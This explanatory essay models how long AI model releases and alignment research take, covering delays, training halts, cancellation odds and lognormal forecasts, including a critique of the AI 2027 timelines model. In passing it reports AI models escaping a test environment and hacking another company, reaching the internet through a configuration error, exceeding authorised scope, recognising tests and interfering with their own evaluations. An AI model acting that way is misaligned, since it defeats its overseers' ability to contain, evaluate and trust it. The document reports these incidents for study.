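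People inside Google gave several explanations for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Bloomberg reported that Google was taking extra time to improve the model's coding. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* relays complaints from current and former employees about layers of management and overlapping coding projects. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), half a dozen current and former staff of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, blamed poor morale. All of these explanations could be true, and the delay could itself have hurt morale. None of the reports gives the number of weeks each problem added, so a planner can't use them to estimate how much sooner a better-managed project would have finished.

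Outsiders sometimes have even less information. When xAI's Grok 3 missed its launch window, *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) suggested that larger training runs might be bringing smaller gains, but also that xAI had a much smaller team than many rivals.

Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro were both late because they reportedly didn't perform well enough. That kind of delay is hard to forecast because competitors keep raising the standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 10 points short of the score its developer wants and gains 2 points a week. It will be ready in five weeks. But if rivals raise the target by *b* points a week, the wait becomes

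10 / (2 − *b*) weeks.

That is 10 weeks if *b* is 1, and 50 weeks if *b* is 1.8. If *b* is 2 or more, the model never catches up, and the developer has to lower its standard or give up. A forecast with a small error in either rate can therefore predict a short delay for a project that ends up cancelled.

The rival model that a training project aims to beat can be superseded quickly. On 10 November 2026 Musk predicted that Grok 5 would exceed Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, within "2 or 3 months". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) notes that Anthropic had introduced two newer models the day before and reported that they were stronger in almost every area it tested.

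### Halts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. The two-week pause in the headline applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

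OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. It was still on hold on 18 August, so the pause lasted at least ten days, and probably longer.

On 7 August OpenAI also paused work on an upcoming model, Astra, wherever that work didn't meet new security requirements, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. But OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

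The length of a halt is therefore a poor estimate of the delay it causes. If a two-week halt affects only work with three weeks of slack, the release date doesn't move. But the date can slip by more than two weeks if engineers have to rebuild systems before work resumes. OpenAI said that the stricter security had delayed its frontier research, but it didn't publish an original release date for Astra, so the delay to that model is unknown.

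Some safeguards also slow the work after it resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. If that computing comes from the same chips, a six-week stage of entirely monitored activity would take up to 7.2 weeks. A forecast should therefore multiply the length of every later monitored stage to account for this, but add the length of a halt only once.

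In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Dating the restart by the announcement would make the pause appear to have lasted 33 days instead of 11.

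*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's halts each covered a whole class of work, so if a developer has several models in progress, a halt would probably delay many of them at once.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters (2026) relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* compares its price with GPT-6 Astra's, which suggests that OpenAI released no public 6.1 version in between.

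Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled or delayed depends on how the forecaster defined the project. OpenAI shelved that model and may never release it, but a project to release "the next Astra model" did finish, later than planned. Gemini 3.5 Pro could also be described either way, since Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. A forecaster has to choose one definition before the outcome is known, or they could later call any cancellation a delay.

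### Betting on a release date

Prediction markets provide probabilities for release dates. In April 2026, odds on the betting market Polymarket implied about a 33% chance that Grok 5 would be released by 30 June, making that date the market's P33, according to Code Mastery Centre's *Grok 5* (2026), an anonymous blog post. A public test version was also expected in the second quarter, after xAI missed a first-quarter target.

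Grok 5 didn't come out by 31 March, the end of its first target period. By August the public target was the end of 2026, according to the software vendor CometAPI. If Musk's November prediction means a release within two or three months, the target is now between 10 January and 10 February 2027. In the 224 days after 31 March, the expected date moved back by at least 285 days, so the expected release was further away at the end of those 224 days than at the start.

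The market was more cautious than the company, but one outcome can't show that 33% was right. Checking such forecasts takes many outcomes, as it does with a research group's P90s. Even if eight independent events each have a 33% chance of happening, there is a 4% chance that none of them will.

A single price also gives only one point on the distribution. To fit a curve, a forecaster needs prices for several dates. Later dates are especially useful because the chance of release should level off below 100% if the model might never come out. For example, prices that approach 85% would imply a 15% chance that the release never happens, apart from distortions such as traders' reluctance to tie up money for years. The name in the contract matters too, because a bet on Gemini 3.5 Pro would normally lose if Google released a better model under another name instead.

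### Adding a chance of cancellation

The cases suggest a simple model. A project that reaches release takes

*T* = *R* + *W* + *S*,

where *R* is the predictable length of the run, *W* is the uncertain time for preparation, repair and testing, and *S* is the delay from any suspension. With probability *q*, the developer cancels the project and *T* doesn't exist. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that a project takes no longer than *t*, given that it reaches release, then

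P(released by *t*) = (1 − *q*) · *F*(*t*).

The named cases can't be used to estimate *q*, because missed dates make better news stories than kept ones and companies rarely publish the plans that would let outsiders count successes. Many cancelled models probably never get a public name. Two days before it released Astra, OpenAI said only that the model was coming "soon", which is too vague to judge as early or late.

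A developer can count its own projects, but it usually has only a few. If it cancelled one of its last ten and initially considered every value of *q* equally likely, it would estimate *q* at (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17%, with a 90% interval from about 3% to 36%.

Here is a hypothetical project, with every input invented:

- The run takes 10 weeks.
- The other work follows a lognormal with a median of 20 weeks and a σ of 0.6, close to the spread estimated earlier for the schedules of IT projects.
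- There is a 20% chance of a suspension that delays the release by six weeks.
- There is a 15% chance of cancellation, independent of everything else.

If the project reaches release, its median duration is 31 weeks, its mean is 35 and its P90 is 55. Only 85% of such projects are ever released. With cancellations included, the chance of release within a year is 75%, the median time to release rises to 34 weeks, and there is no P90 because fewer than 90% of projects reach release.

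A forecaster might instead try to represent cancellation with a long tail. The lognormal in the next table has the same 34-week median and the same chance of release within two years, which requires a σ of 1.09.

| Time since the start | Released, with a 15% chance of cancellation | Released, according to the lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 weeks | 0% | 13% |
| 26 weeks | 26% | 40% |
| 1 year | 75% | 65% |
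| 2 years | 85% | 85% |
| 5 years | 85% | 97% |

The lognormal gives a 13% chance of release before the ten-week run could finish. It also treats most of the cancelled projects as if they will be released several years later. Widening the tail to account for cancelled projects has made the forecast worse for the projects that succeed. A different heavy-tailed curve might fit the first two years better, but it would still assign completion dates to cancelled projects.

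Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the hypothetical project | Chance of release within a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| The run takes 11 weeks instead of 10 | 74% |
| The six-week suspension is certain | 71% |
| σ for the other work is 0.9 instead of 0.6 | 67% |
| The chance of cancellation is 30% instead of 15% | 62% |

The chance of cancellation matters most here, but there is less public information about it than about any other number in the forecast. A 10% error in the length of the run hardly matters, even though the run is the part developers can calculate best.

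The durations of released projects don't reveal whether longer projects are more likely to be cancelled. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance of cancelling a project each week until it finishes, instead of a fixed 15% chance overall. About 16% of projects are then cancelled, and the longest are the most likely to be. Yet the average duration of released projects falls only from 35 weeks to 34. A developer that records only releases would hardly notice the difference, so it needs to log each cancellation and the date work stopped.

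Those dates also affect the budget. If cancelled projects in the original example stop after 30 weeks on average, the developer spends an average of 34 weeks on each project it starts. Only 85% of them produce a release, so each released model takes about 40 weeks of project time, not 35.

Outsiders often don't hear about a cancellation when it happens. If the hypothetical developer never announces cancellations, the chance that the project has been or will be cancelled rises from 15% to 60% after a year of silence and to 97% after two, by the same rule as for problems that may be insoluble. Evidence that people are still working on the model should lower these figures, although Google's staff were still working on Gemini 3.5 Pro a few months before the company shelved it.

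## Alignment research: what the record shows

No public dataset seems to pair estimated with actual durations for alignment projects. Fellowship programmes and funders may have the data to build one, since they collect plans from applicants and reports from the people they support. Until someone does, forecasters have little evidence beyond a few retrospectives, one researcher's account of his own pace, and some goals with target dates.

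The retrospectives rarely give both a planned and an actual date. *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, from the alignment research company Conjecture, says that raising money from the field's usual funders took much longer than expected, but gives no figure. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a programme of up to five weeks that started two weeks late. If it then ran for the full five weeks, it ended seven weeks after its planned start, a ratio of actual to planned time of 1.4. About 15 people took part, although 298 had signed up. *Have we already lost?* reviews the field's plans from 2024 and concludes that some of the more ambitious technical ones "have not paid out". It gives no start dates for those plans, so they can't be included even as censored cases.

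### Bounded projects

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt says that after more than a year of little progress, he completed one project every four months on average. His examples come from machine learning and mathematics, so not all of these projects were alignment work.

One project every four months is a rate of output, and how long each project took depends on how many he worked on at once. Each took about four calendar months if he worked on one at a time, or about a year if he usually had three under way. He doesn't say how many he worked on at once or how many he abandoned.

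For small tasks, he reports that his time estimates are off by about 30% on average, "albeit with large tails". If his estimates were medians and the errors lognormal, σ would be about 0.36, half the figure for the SiP software tasks. But then only one task in a hundred would take more than 2.3 times its estimate, which is hardly a large tail, so a single σ probably can't describe both his typical errors and his worst ones.

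He got this accurate by splitting work into tasks of 20 minutes to two hours and logging the actual times every day. Whole projects are harder to predict, even with this method. A four-month project takes roughly 600 working hours, and if it consisted of 600 one-hour tasks with independent errors of this size, the total would vary by only about 1.5%. Nobody forecasts research that well, because most of the uncertainty is about which tasks the project will need.

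Fellowships last a fixed number of weeks, so fellows adjust a project's scope to fit the end date. Suppose many fellows in a ten-week fellowship each start a project like the researcher's, with a median duration of six weeks and a P90 of twenty. By week ten, 29% of the projects would still be unfinished. Those fellows narrow the question or write up what they have, while the ones who finish early add experiments. Every project is then recorded as taking ten weeks. A lognormal fitted to those records has a σ of zero and assigns zero probability to the next project taking longer than ten weeks.

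A programme could avoid this by recording whether each fellow completed the original plan, and when. Anyone who didn't is a censored case at ten weeks. Even the share of completed plans is useful, because it gives one point on the curve, and a longer programme with similar projects would give another. If fellows complete 71% of plans within ten weeks and 90% within twenty, then

σ = ln(20/10) / (1.28 − 0.55) = 0.95

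and the median is 5.9 weeks, almost exactly the researcher's curve.

Anthropic comes closest to publishing planned and actual dates side by side, in *Previous goals*, its archive of completed or changed safety goals. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal of world-class internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses), with a target date of 1 January 2027. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after 229 calendar days instead of the planned 316, an actual-to-planned ratio of 0.72.

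One early finish is weak evidence about alignment research. The goal concerned misuse of AI, and Anthropic both set the test and judged whether it had passed. There is also a selection effect, because in autumn 2026 the archive can list a goal due in January 2027 as completed only if it was finished early.

Target dates can also change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* notes that on 5 May 2026 the company changed the target date for its "Moonshot R&D" projects. An overrun ratio for those projects should use the original date.

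### Two dated goals for open-ended problems

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended after about ten of its planned 48 months. Its four-year goal would have been hard to meet in any case, partly because the team reportedly lacked computing power. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the work said that the team of about 25 never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

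The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or most of it in the final year. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Because the team didn't get the resources the goal depended on, we can't tell from the outcome whether four years would have been enough with them.

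Standard methods for censored cases assume that whatever stopped the work was unrelated to how much longer it would have taken. That assumption may not hold for Superalignment, which ended amid resignations and a dispute over resources that may or may not have been related to slow progress. Its ten months therefore give a lower bound on the project's duration but very little information about its difficulty. They are more useful as a warning that a team may dissolve before reaching its goal. A team with a hypothetical 20% chance of dissolving each year has a 41% chance of lasting four years.

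The other goal has not yet reached its deadline. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, was to reach the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years.

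The dates for these two standards are years apart, so the 2027 goal probably wasn't his median forecast. If, for example, his median was five years and his P90 was ten, the lognormal through those points would have a σ of 0.54. It would give a 12% chance of success by the end of 2027 and about 2% by the start of that year, the other possible meaning of "by 2027".

The evidence since then is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a slump in 2024–2025. Methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones, different teams got different maps of the same model, and lie detection attempts generally did no better than simpler techniques. Researchers then stopped looking for one master technique and tried many, and the field is starting to feel exciting again.

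Some of the newer tools are in practical use. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into plain English before releasing the model. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested that the model recognised the test more than 5% of the time, although in most of them the model almost never mentioned this in its visible reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of how it assessed alignment.

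Being an important part of an assessment is a much lower standard than reliably detecting most problems. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that researchers should treat interpretability as one of several useful safeguards and stop expecting it to be a dependable detector on its own. If that is right, interpretability could keep improving and still miss the goal as worded.

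Measuring "most" requires knowing how many problems exist. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to diagnose it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This experiment could become a test. If a method found all of 20 planted flaws, a forecaster could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of flaws of that kind. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to spot. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic seems to have said what detection rate would count as success.

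### Mathematical conjectures

Two goals are too few to show how long open-ended problems usually take. Mathematics has a longer record, with known dates for when conjectures were posed and settled. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) uses 144 conjectures collected from Wikipedia, of which 60 were settled and 84 were open at the time.

Including the open ones makes a large difference to the estimate. If the hazard rate is constant, the best estimate of the mean duration is the total time spent on all cases divided by the number finished. In the earlier example of four finished projects and a fifth abandoned after twelve weeks, that is 36 weeks divided by four, or nine weeks, whereas the finished projects average six. For the conjectures, Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which doesn't assume a constant hazard rate. For each age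 at which somebody settled a conjecture, it takes the conjectures that had been open until then, calculates the share that stayed open, and multiplies these shares together. A conjecture posed 30 years ago and still unsettled counts as open up to age 30 and then drops out of the calculation.

Both analyses found that a constant hazard fits reasonably well, but their estimates of its size differ. A lognormal with a σ of 1.2 also fit Hisano and Sornette's data about equally well.

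| Curve | Median | Mean | Solved within 4 years | Solved within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergal, exponential | 117 years | 169 years | 2% | 6% |
| Hisano and Sornette, exponential | 69 years | 100 years | 4% | 10% |
| Hisano and Sornette, lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 1% | 6% |

They also couldn't rule out a third curve, which has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.5 and therefore an infinite mean. So the best long record of open-ended problems gives a rough median but can't establish the shape of the tail.

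As mathematics grew, the number of conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's list rose by about 2% a year, so most are fairly recent and few have had time to take centuries. They show that this makes very long durations rare among the solved conjectures, whatever the true distribution. A list of finished alignment projects would have the same bias. If the number of new projects grows by 30% a year, five-year projects will be only about a quarter as common among those finishing this year as they would be in a field of constant size.

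They also forecast when mathematicians would settle P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. They put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%. That seems to assume a 1% chance each year for the 53 years after the problem was stated in 1971. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 years, and the same yearly rate gives only an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining 12. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

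If alignment resembled a famous conjecture, a four-year goal would have a 1% to 4% chance of being met. This may be too low, because conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous, so the lists leave out many easy ones. A typical conjecture also never has 25 people working on it full-time, and a partial solution to alignment could be valuable in a way that half a proof often isn't. The estimate may also be too high, because a conjecture has a precise statement and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while alignment has neither advantage. Bergal suggests using the data only as a starting point for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

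The old rates may not last in mathematics either. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its then unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If AI raised Bergal's hazard tenfold, the median time to a solution would fall to 12 years, and the chance of a solution within four years would rise to 21%. So far, the gains may be mostly on easier problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI models as very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit".

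### How much work is there in total?

Some alignment researchers compare the time needed to build aligned and unaligned AI. They imagine two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but keeps a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. They propose that the careful project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two calendar years, the careful one would take at least three, and if the reckless one took ten, at least twelve.

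The case for expecting a delay rests mostly on analogies. Space probes, hospital equipment and secure operating systems all take more design and testing than versions that are allowed to fail. These comparisons make some delay plausible, but nobody has measured it for advanced AI. The proposal gives only the difference in time between two projects, so it doesn't provide a date for either. A project with a 25% chance of success will usually fail, and there might not be a second attempt.

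Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes an optimistic researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. He thinks alignment has turned out to be easier than people feared, because developers can get it wrong repeatedly without disaster. He expects progress to be smooth enough for people to learn from mistakes before any one model gains a decisive advantage. The article also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the problem, still fears there won't be enough time to iterate. Much of the disagreement about how long alignment research will take is therefore about whether people can survive failed attempts.

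Others try to estimate the total work directly. One person in the field guesses that alignment is 10–20% done, after somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work. Both ranges are rough, and together they imply a total of between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, with the high end 15 times the low end.

Because the field is growing, the remaining time is less uncertain than the remaining work. Finishing takes 3.3 doublings of the cumulative work if 10% is done now, and 2.3 if 20% is done. Assuming the cumulative work doubles every three years, that means seven to ten more years. This also assumes that researchers can divide the work among any number of people and that none of the work so far was a dead end.

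Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, disputes the first assumption. He argues that adding researchers doesn't shorten the parts of the work that need serial time, because each step depends on what somebody learned from the one before. In the simplest model, *n* times as many researchers finish in

*S* + *P*/*n*,

where *S* is the serial time and *P* is the time that today's researchers would need for the rest. With four serial years and six others, the work takes ten years now, seven with twice as many people, and 4.6 with ten times as many. No number of people gets it below four.

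One reply is that more researchers can shorten the serial time by trying more routes to each step at once, as long as the routes don't all fail for the same reason. Another is that automation can speed up an individual step, which extra people often can't do. This was essentially OpenAI's plan for Superalignment, which was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use it on the rest of the problem.

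### Faster experiments and faster answers

In August 2026 Anthropic described a system that develops and tests remedies for misaligned behaviour, according to the German trade article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*. The system searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model with it and keeps whatever works. It improved the scores for all ten types of misbehaviour studied, each on its own benchmark, without reducing the models' general abilities. Human researchers mainly judged the results instead of developing the methods.

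As the article points out, better scores on ten benchmarks don't show that a model behaves well outside them. Keeping whichever methods score best also favours lucky results. If 20 methods have no real effect but their scores contain random error, the best of them will look, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. A fresh test would reveal this, and a forecast should include the time it takes.

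Red-teaming provides a direct comparison of durations. Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions from a bounty programme that had rewarded outsiders for getting past the company's safeguards, using three generations of those safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and generation. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programme took weeks to months. If that means two weeks to three months, the system was 7 to 90 times as fast in calendar time. The saving in working time is unknown, because bounty hunters rarely work full-time on one question and the system may have run many attempts in parallel.

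Attacks on safeguards suit automation because it is fairly easy to see whether they worked. Answers to research questions are harder to judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, because even agents that succeed half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. Still, the cases clearly show that agents can finish experiments without producing an answer that experts accept.

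OpenAI's claims for its own system are similarly limited. In September, the company said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, so a project would also have to wait for people to step in.

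AI has saved mathematicians a lot of time on some problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues got results in a day or two that might each have taken an expert a few months. In the same article, Tao warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If an AI system spent two days on each problem and solved one in twenty, each solution would take an average of 40 days of machine time, but anyone who heard only about the successes would estimate two.

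Suppose each round of research takes two days to choose an experiment, five to run it and three to check and interpret the result. A project that needs ten rounds then takes 100 working days. If automation cuts the running time from five days to one, each round takes six days and the project takes 60. Running experiments five times as fast therefore makes the whole project only about 1.7 times as fast. That gain would disappear if faster experiments led researchers to choose them less carefully and so need 17 rounds instead of ten.

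Checking may take longer when the researcher is an AI system. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) describes a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that misaligned behaviour by its models could compromise the safety research those models carry out. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate them. If checking took seven days instead of three in the example, each round would again take ten days, and automation would save no time.

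A research group that adopts these tools should therefore record, for each question, both the date the experiments end and the date someone outside the project accepts the answer. Only the second date shows whether automation has shortened the research.

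## Forecasts of AI research built from lognormals

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It came with *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the most complete published forecast that divides a large AI research effort into stages and gives them lognormal durations. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

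They used two models. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long people need to do the tasks the systems can complete. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", adds up the time needed for separate stages. Lifland gave it significantly more weight.

### Seven gaps in a row

The gaps model works as follows:

1. Forecast when AI systems will "saturate" RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, by scoring about as well as the best human would in eight hours.
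2. List what such a system would still lack, and define a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before. They can then only be reached in order.
3. Give an 80% interval for the time between each milestone and the next. For most gaps, the bounds become the P10 and P90 of a lognormal, so the median has to be their geometric mean.
4. Draw a length for each gap, with a correlation of 0.7, because if one ability is hard to achieve the others probably are too.
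5. Add up the gaps.
6. Convert the total to calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development, and subtract the lead that a company's internal models have over its public ones.

The gaps are in months of progress at the 2024 rate, so they equal calendar months only if that rate continues. The table gives medians with 80% intervals in brackets. Two forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the gaps. The σ and mean columns are calculated from Lifland's intervals.

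| Gap | Lifland | σ | Mean | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon: month-long coding tasks | 18 [2, 144] | – | – | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Engineering complexity: large codebases | 3 [0.5, 18] | 1.40 | 8.0 | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Feedback loops: vague goals, no tests provided | 6 [0.8, 45] | 1.57 | 20.6 | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
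| Parallel projects | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 0.81 | 2.0 | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
| Specialization in a company's own work | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.97 | 2.8 | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 [1, 48] | 1.51 | 21.7 | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Unknown unknowns | 5.5 [1, 30] | 1.33 | 13.2 | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |

The time-horizon gap has no σ because a simulation calculates it from the number of doublings needed and the time per doubling. Lifland's medians are about five doublings and three months per doubling.

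His medians for the other six gaps add up to 24.5 months and his means to 68, so the sum of the medians is almost two thirds lower. With a correlation of 0.7, the six gaps together have a median of about 30 months and a P90 of about 150.

The last gap is for work that nobody has thought of. At Lifland's medians, it is about 13% of the total, which includes the time-horizon gap. That is small compared with the overrun on the software rewrite, which took four times as long as planned. The correlation helps a little because it makes this gap longer when the others are long.

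### Where two of the intervals came from

For engineering complexity, Lifland judged that moving to a much larger codebase was like quadrupling the amount of code in a task. That is two doublings, which take six months at three months each. He halved this to three months because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder, and added "a factor of 6 on each side", which gives a range of 0.5 to 18 months. The σ of 1.40 comes entirely from the factor of six, which he says roughly matched his intuitions.

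For feedback loops, he multiplied three guesses:

- Taking away the automatic scoring that lets an AI system try many solutions and keep the best would add 1 to 18 months.
- That covers only 5–50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the figure has to be scaled up.
- Earlier milestones will already have covered most of the distance, leaving 10–50% of it.

He asked an AI model, o3-mini, to combine the three guesses and got 0.8 to 45 months. His text gives the scaling factor as 2 to 10, but 5–50% corresponds to 2 to 20. If the guesses are independent lognormals and the factor is 2 to 20, their product has a median of 6.0 months and an interval of 0.8 to 45, exactly as he reports. With 2 to 10, the interval would be 0.7 to 27 and the mean about 12 months instead of 21. So the "10" is probably a mistake in the write-up.

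Lifland gives reasons for every number, and readers can check those reasons. But the numbers are judgements about systems that didn't exist, and there was no record of past gaps to test them against. Here σ measures how unsure one person felt, whereas in the software records it was estimated from thousands of finished tasks.

### How much of the tail comes from the curve

The lognormal for the feedback-loops gap gives a 10% chance of 45 months or more and a 1% chance of more than 19 years. The longest tenth of cases contributes 61% of the mean. Capping those cases at 45 months would lower the mean from 21 months to 12.5.

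Other curves fit Lifland's median and interval equally well:

| Curve for the feedback-loops gap | Mean | P99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform | 15 months | 71 months |
| Lognormal | 21 months | 233 months |
| Log-logistic | 67 months | 405 months |

The choice matters mainly for the late end of the forecast and hardly affects the median date.

Taking the median from the bounds also means that a more optimistic answer can produce a longer average. If Lifland had become more hopeful about an easy solution and lowered the bottom of the interval from 0.8 months to 0.2, leaving the top at 45, the median would have halved to three months, but σ would have risen to 2.1 and the mean to 28 months.

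The rule also fits FutureSearch's answers badly. Its stated median for feedback loops is 18.3 months, but the geometric mean of its bounds is 9.9. If the simulation used only the bounds, FutureSearch's six medians would add up to 46 months instead of the 62 its forecasters gave.

### What the forecasters predicted

| | Median | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
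| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |

The early ends of these intervals are within about a year of each other, but the forecasters disagreed much more about the middle and the late end. Jurkovic was more optimistic about most of the gaps and also expected the starting point, RE-Bench saturation, to come soon. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ended in November 2026, while Lifland's ended in January 2031.

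The scenario's date was a mode. According to a note the AI Futures Project later added to its website, 2027 was the year the project considered most likely when the scenario was published, and its medians were somewhat later. As with the researcher's six weeks, a reader who mistook the mode for the median would have expected events earlier than the project's medians implied.

All the forecasts assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no major supply disruption. Lifland adjusted for other factors outside the model, which moved his median to 2030. But the gaps model leaves out the possibility that the effort never succeeds.

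### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models. Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

Part of the dispute was about the models' structure, which titotal argued was too complicated for so little data and included a RE-Bench stage that served no purpose. The reply basically accepts the second point, blaming time pressure. On complexity, it argues that a forecaster who leaves a factor out of the model still has to allow for it by intuition, which is less transparent. That is a fair defence of listing the gaps, but their sizes remain just as uncertain.

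A more technical objection concerned the time horizon. Lifland put 45% on a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, then even infinitely many doublings take only

*t* / (1 − *d*)

months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and *d* at 0.9, that is 45 months. titotal pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on where the AI systems start. They could begin with a horizon of nanoseconds and still reach any target within 45 months. In this version, an apparently open-ended duration has a hard maximum.

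The reply says that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a slower first doubling. It defends accelerating growth by arguing that an AI system better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon. This supports some acceleration eventually, but doesn't determine *d*. When Lifland later estimated the difficulty of different doublings without looking at the consequences, one comparison implied a *d* of 0.93 and another 0.7. With the same first doubling, the limits would be 64 and 15 months, respectively.

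titotal also found an error by running the simpler model backwards. Its figures for how much AI had sped up research dropped below 1 in the past, as if early AI tools had made researchers slower than having none. The code raised the speed-up exponentially from about 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland had meant to do this only for the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the intended speed-up was 1.87, but the code used 3.06.

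The speed-up applied only to algorithms, which the model treated as half of all progress. With these figures, 40 months of progress at the 2024 rate would take 26 calendar months under the intended rule, but 21 under the code. The error made the simpler model's median about nine months too early. Because the speed-up depends on the fraction of the total gap already crossed, it shortens a 400-month gap by the same factor as a 40-month one. Correcting the error therefore shifts the whole distribution but barely changes its relative width, apart from the effect of other calendar-based assumptions.

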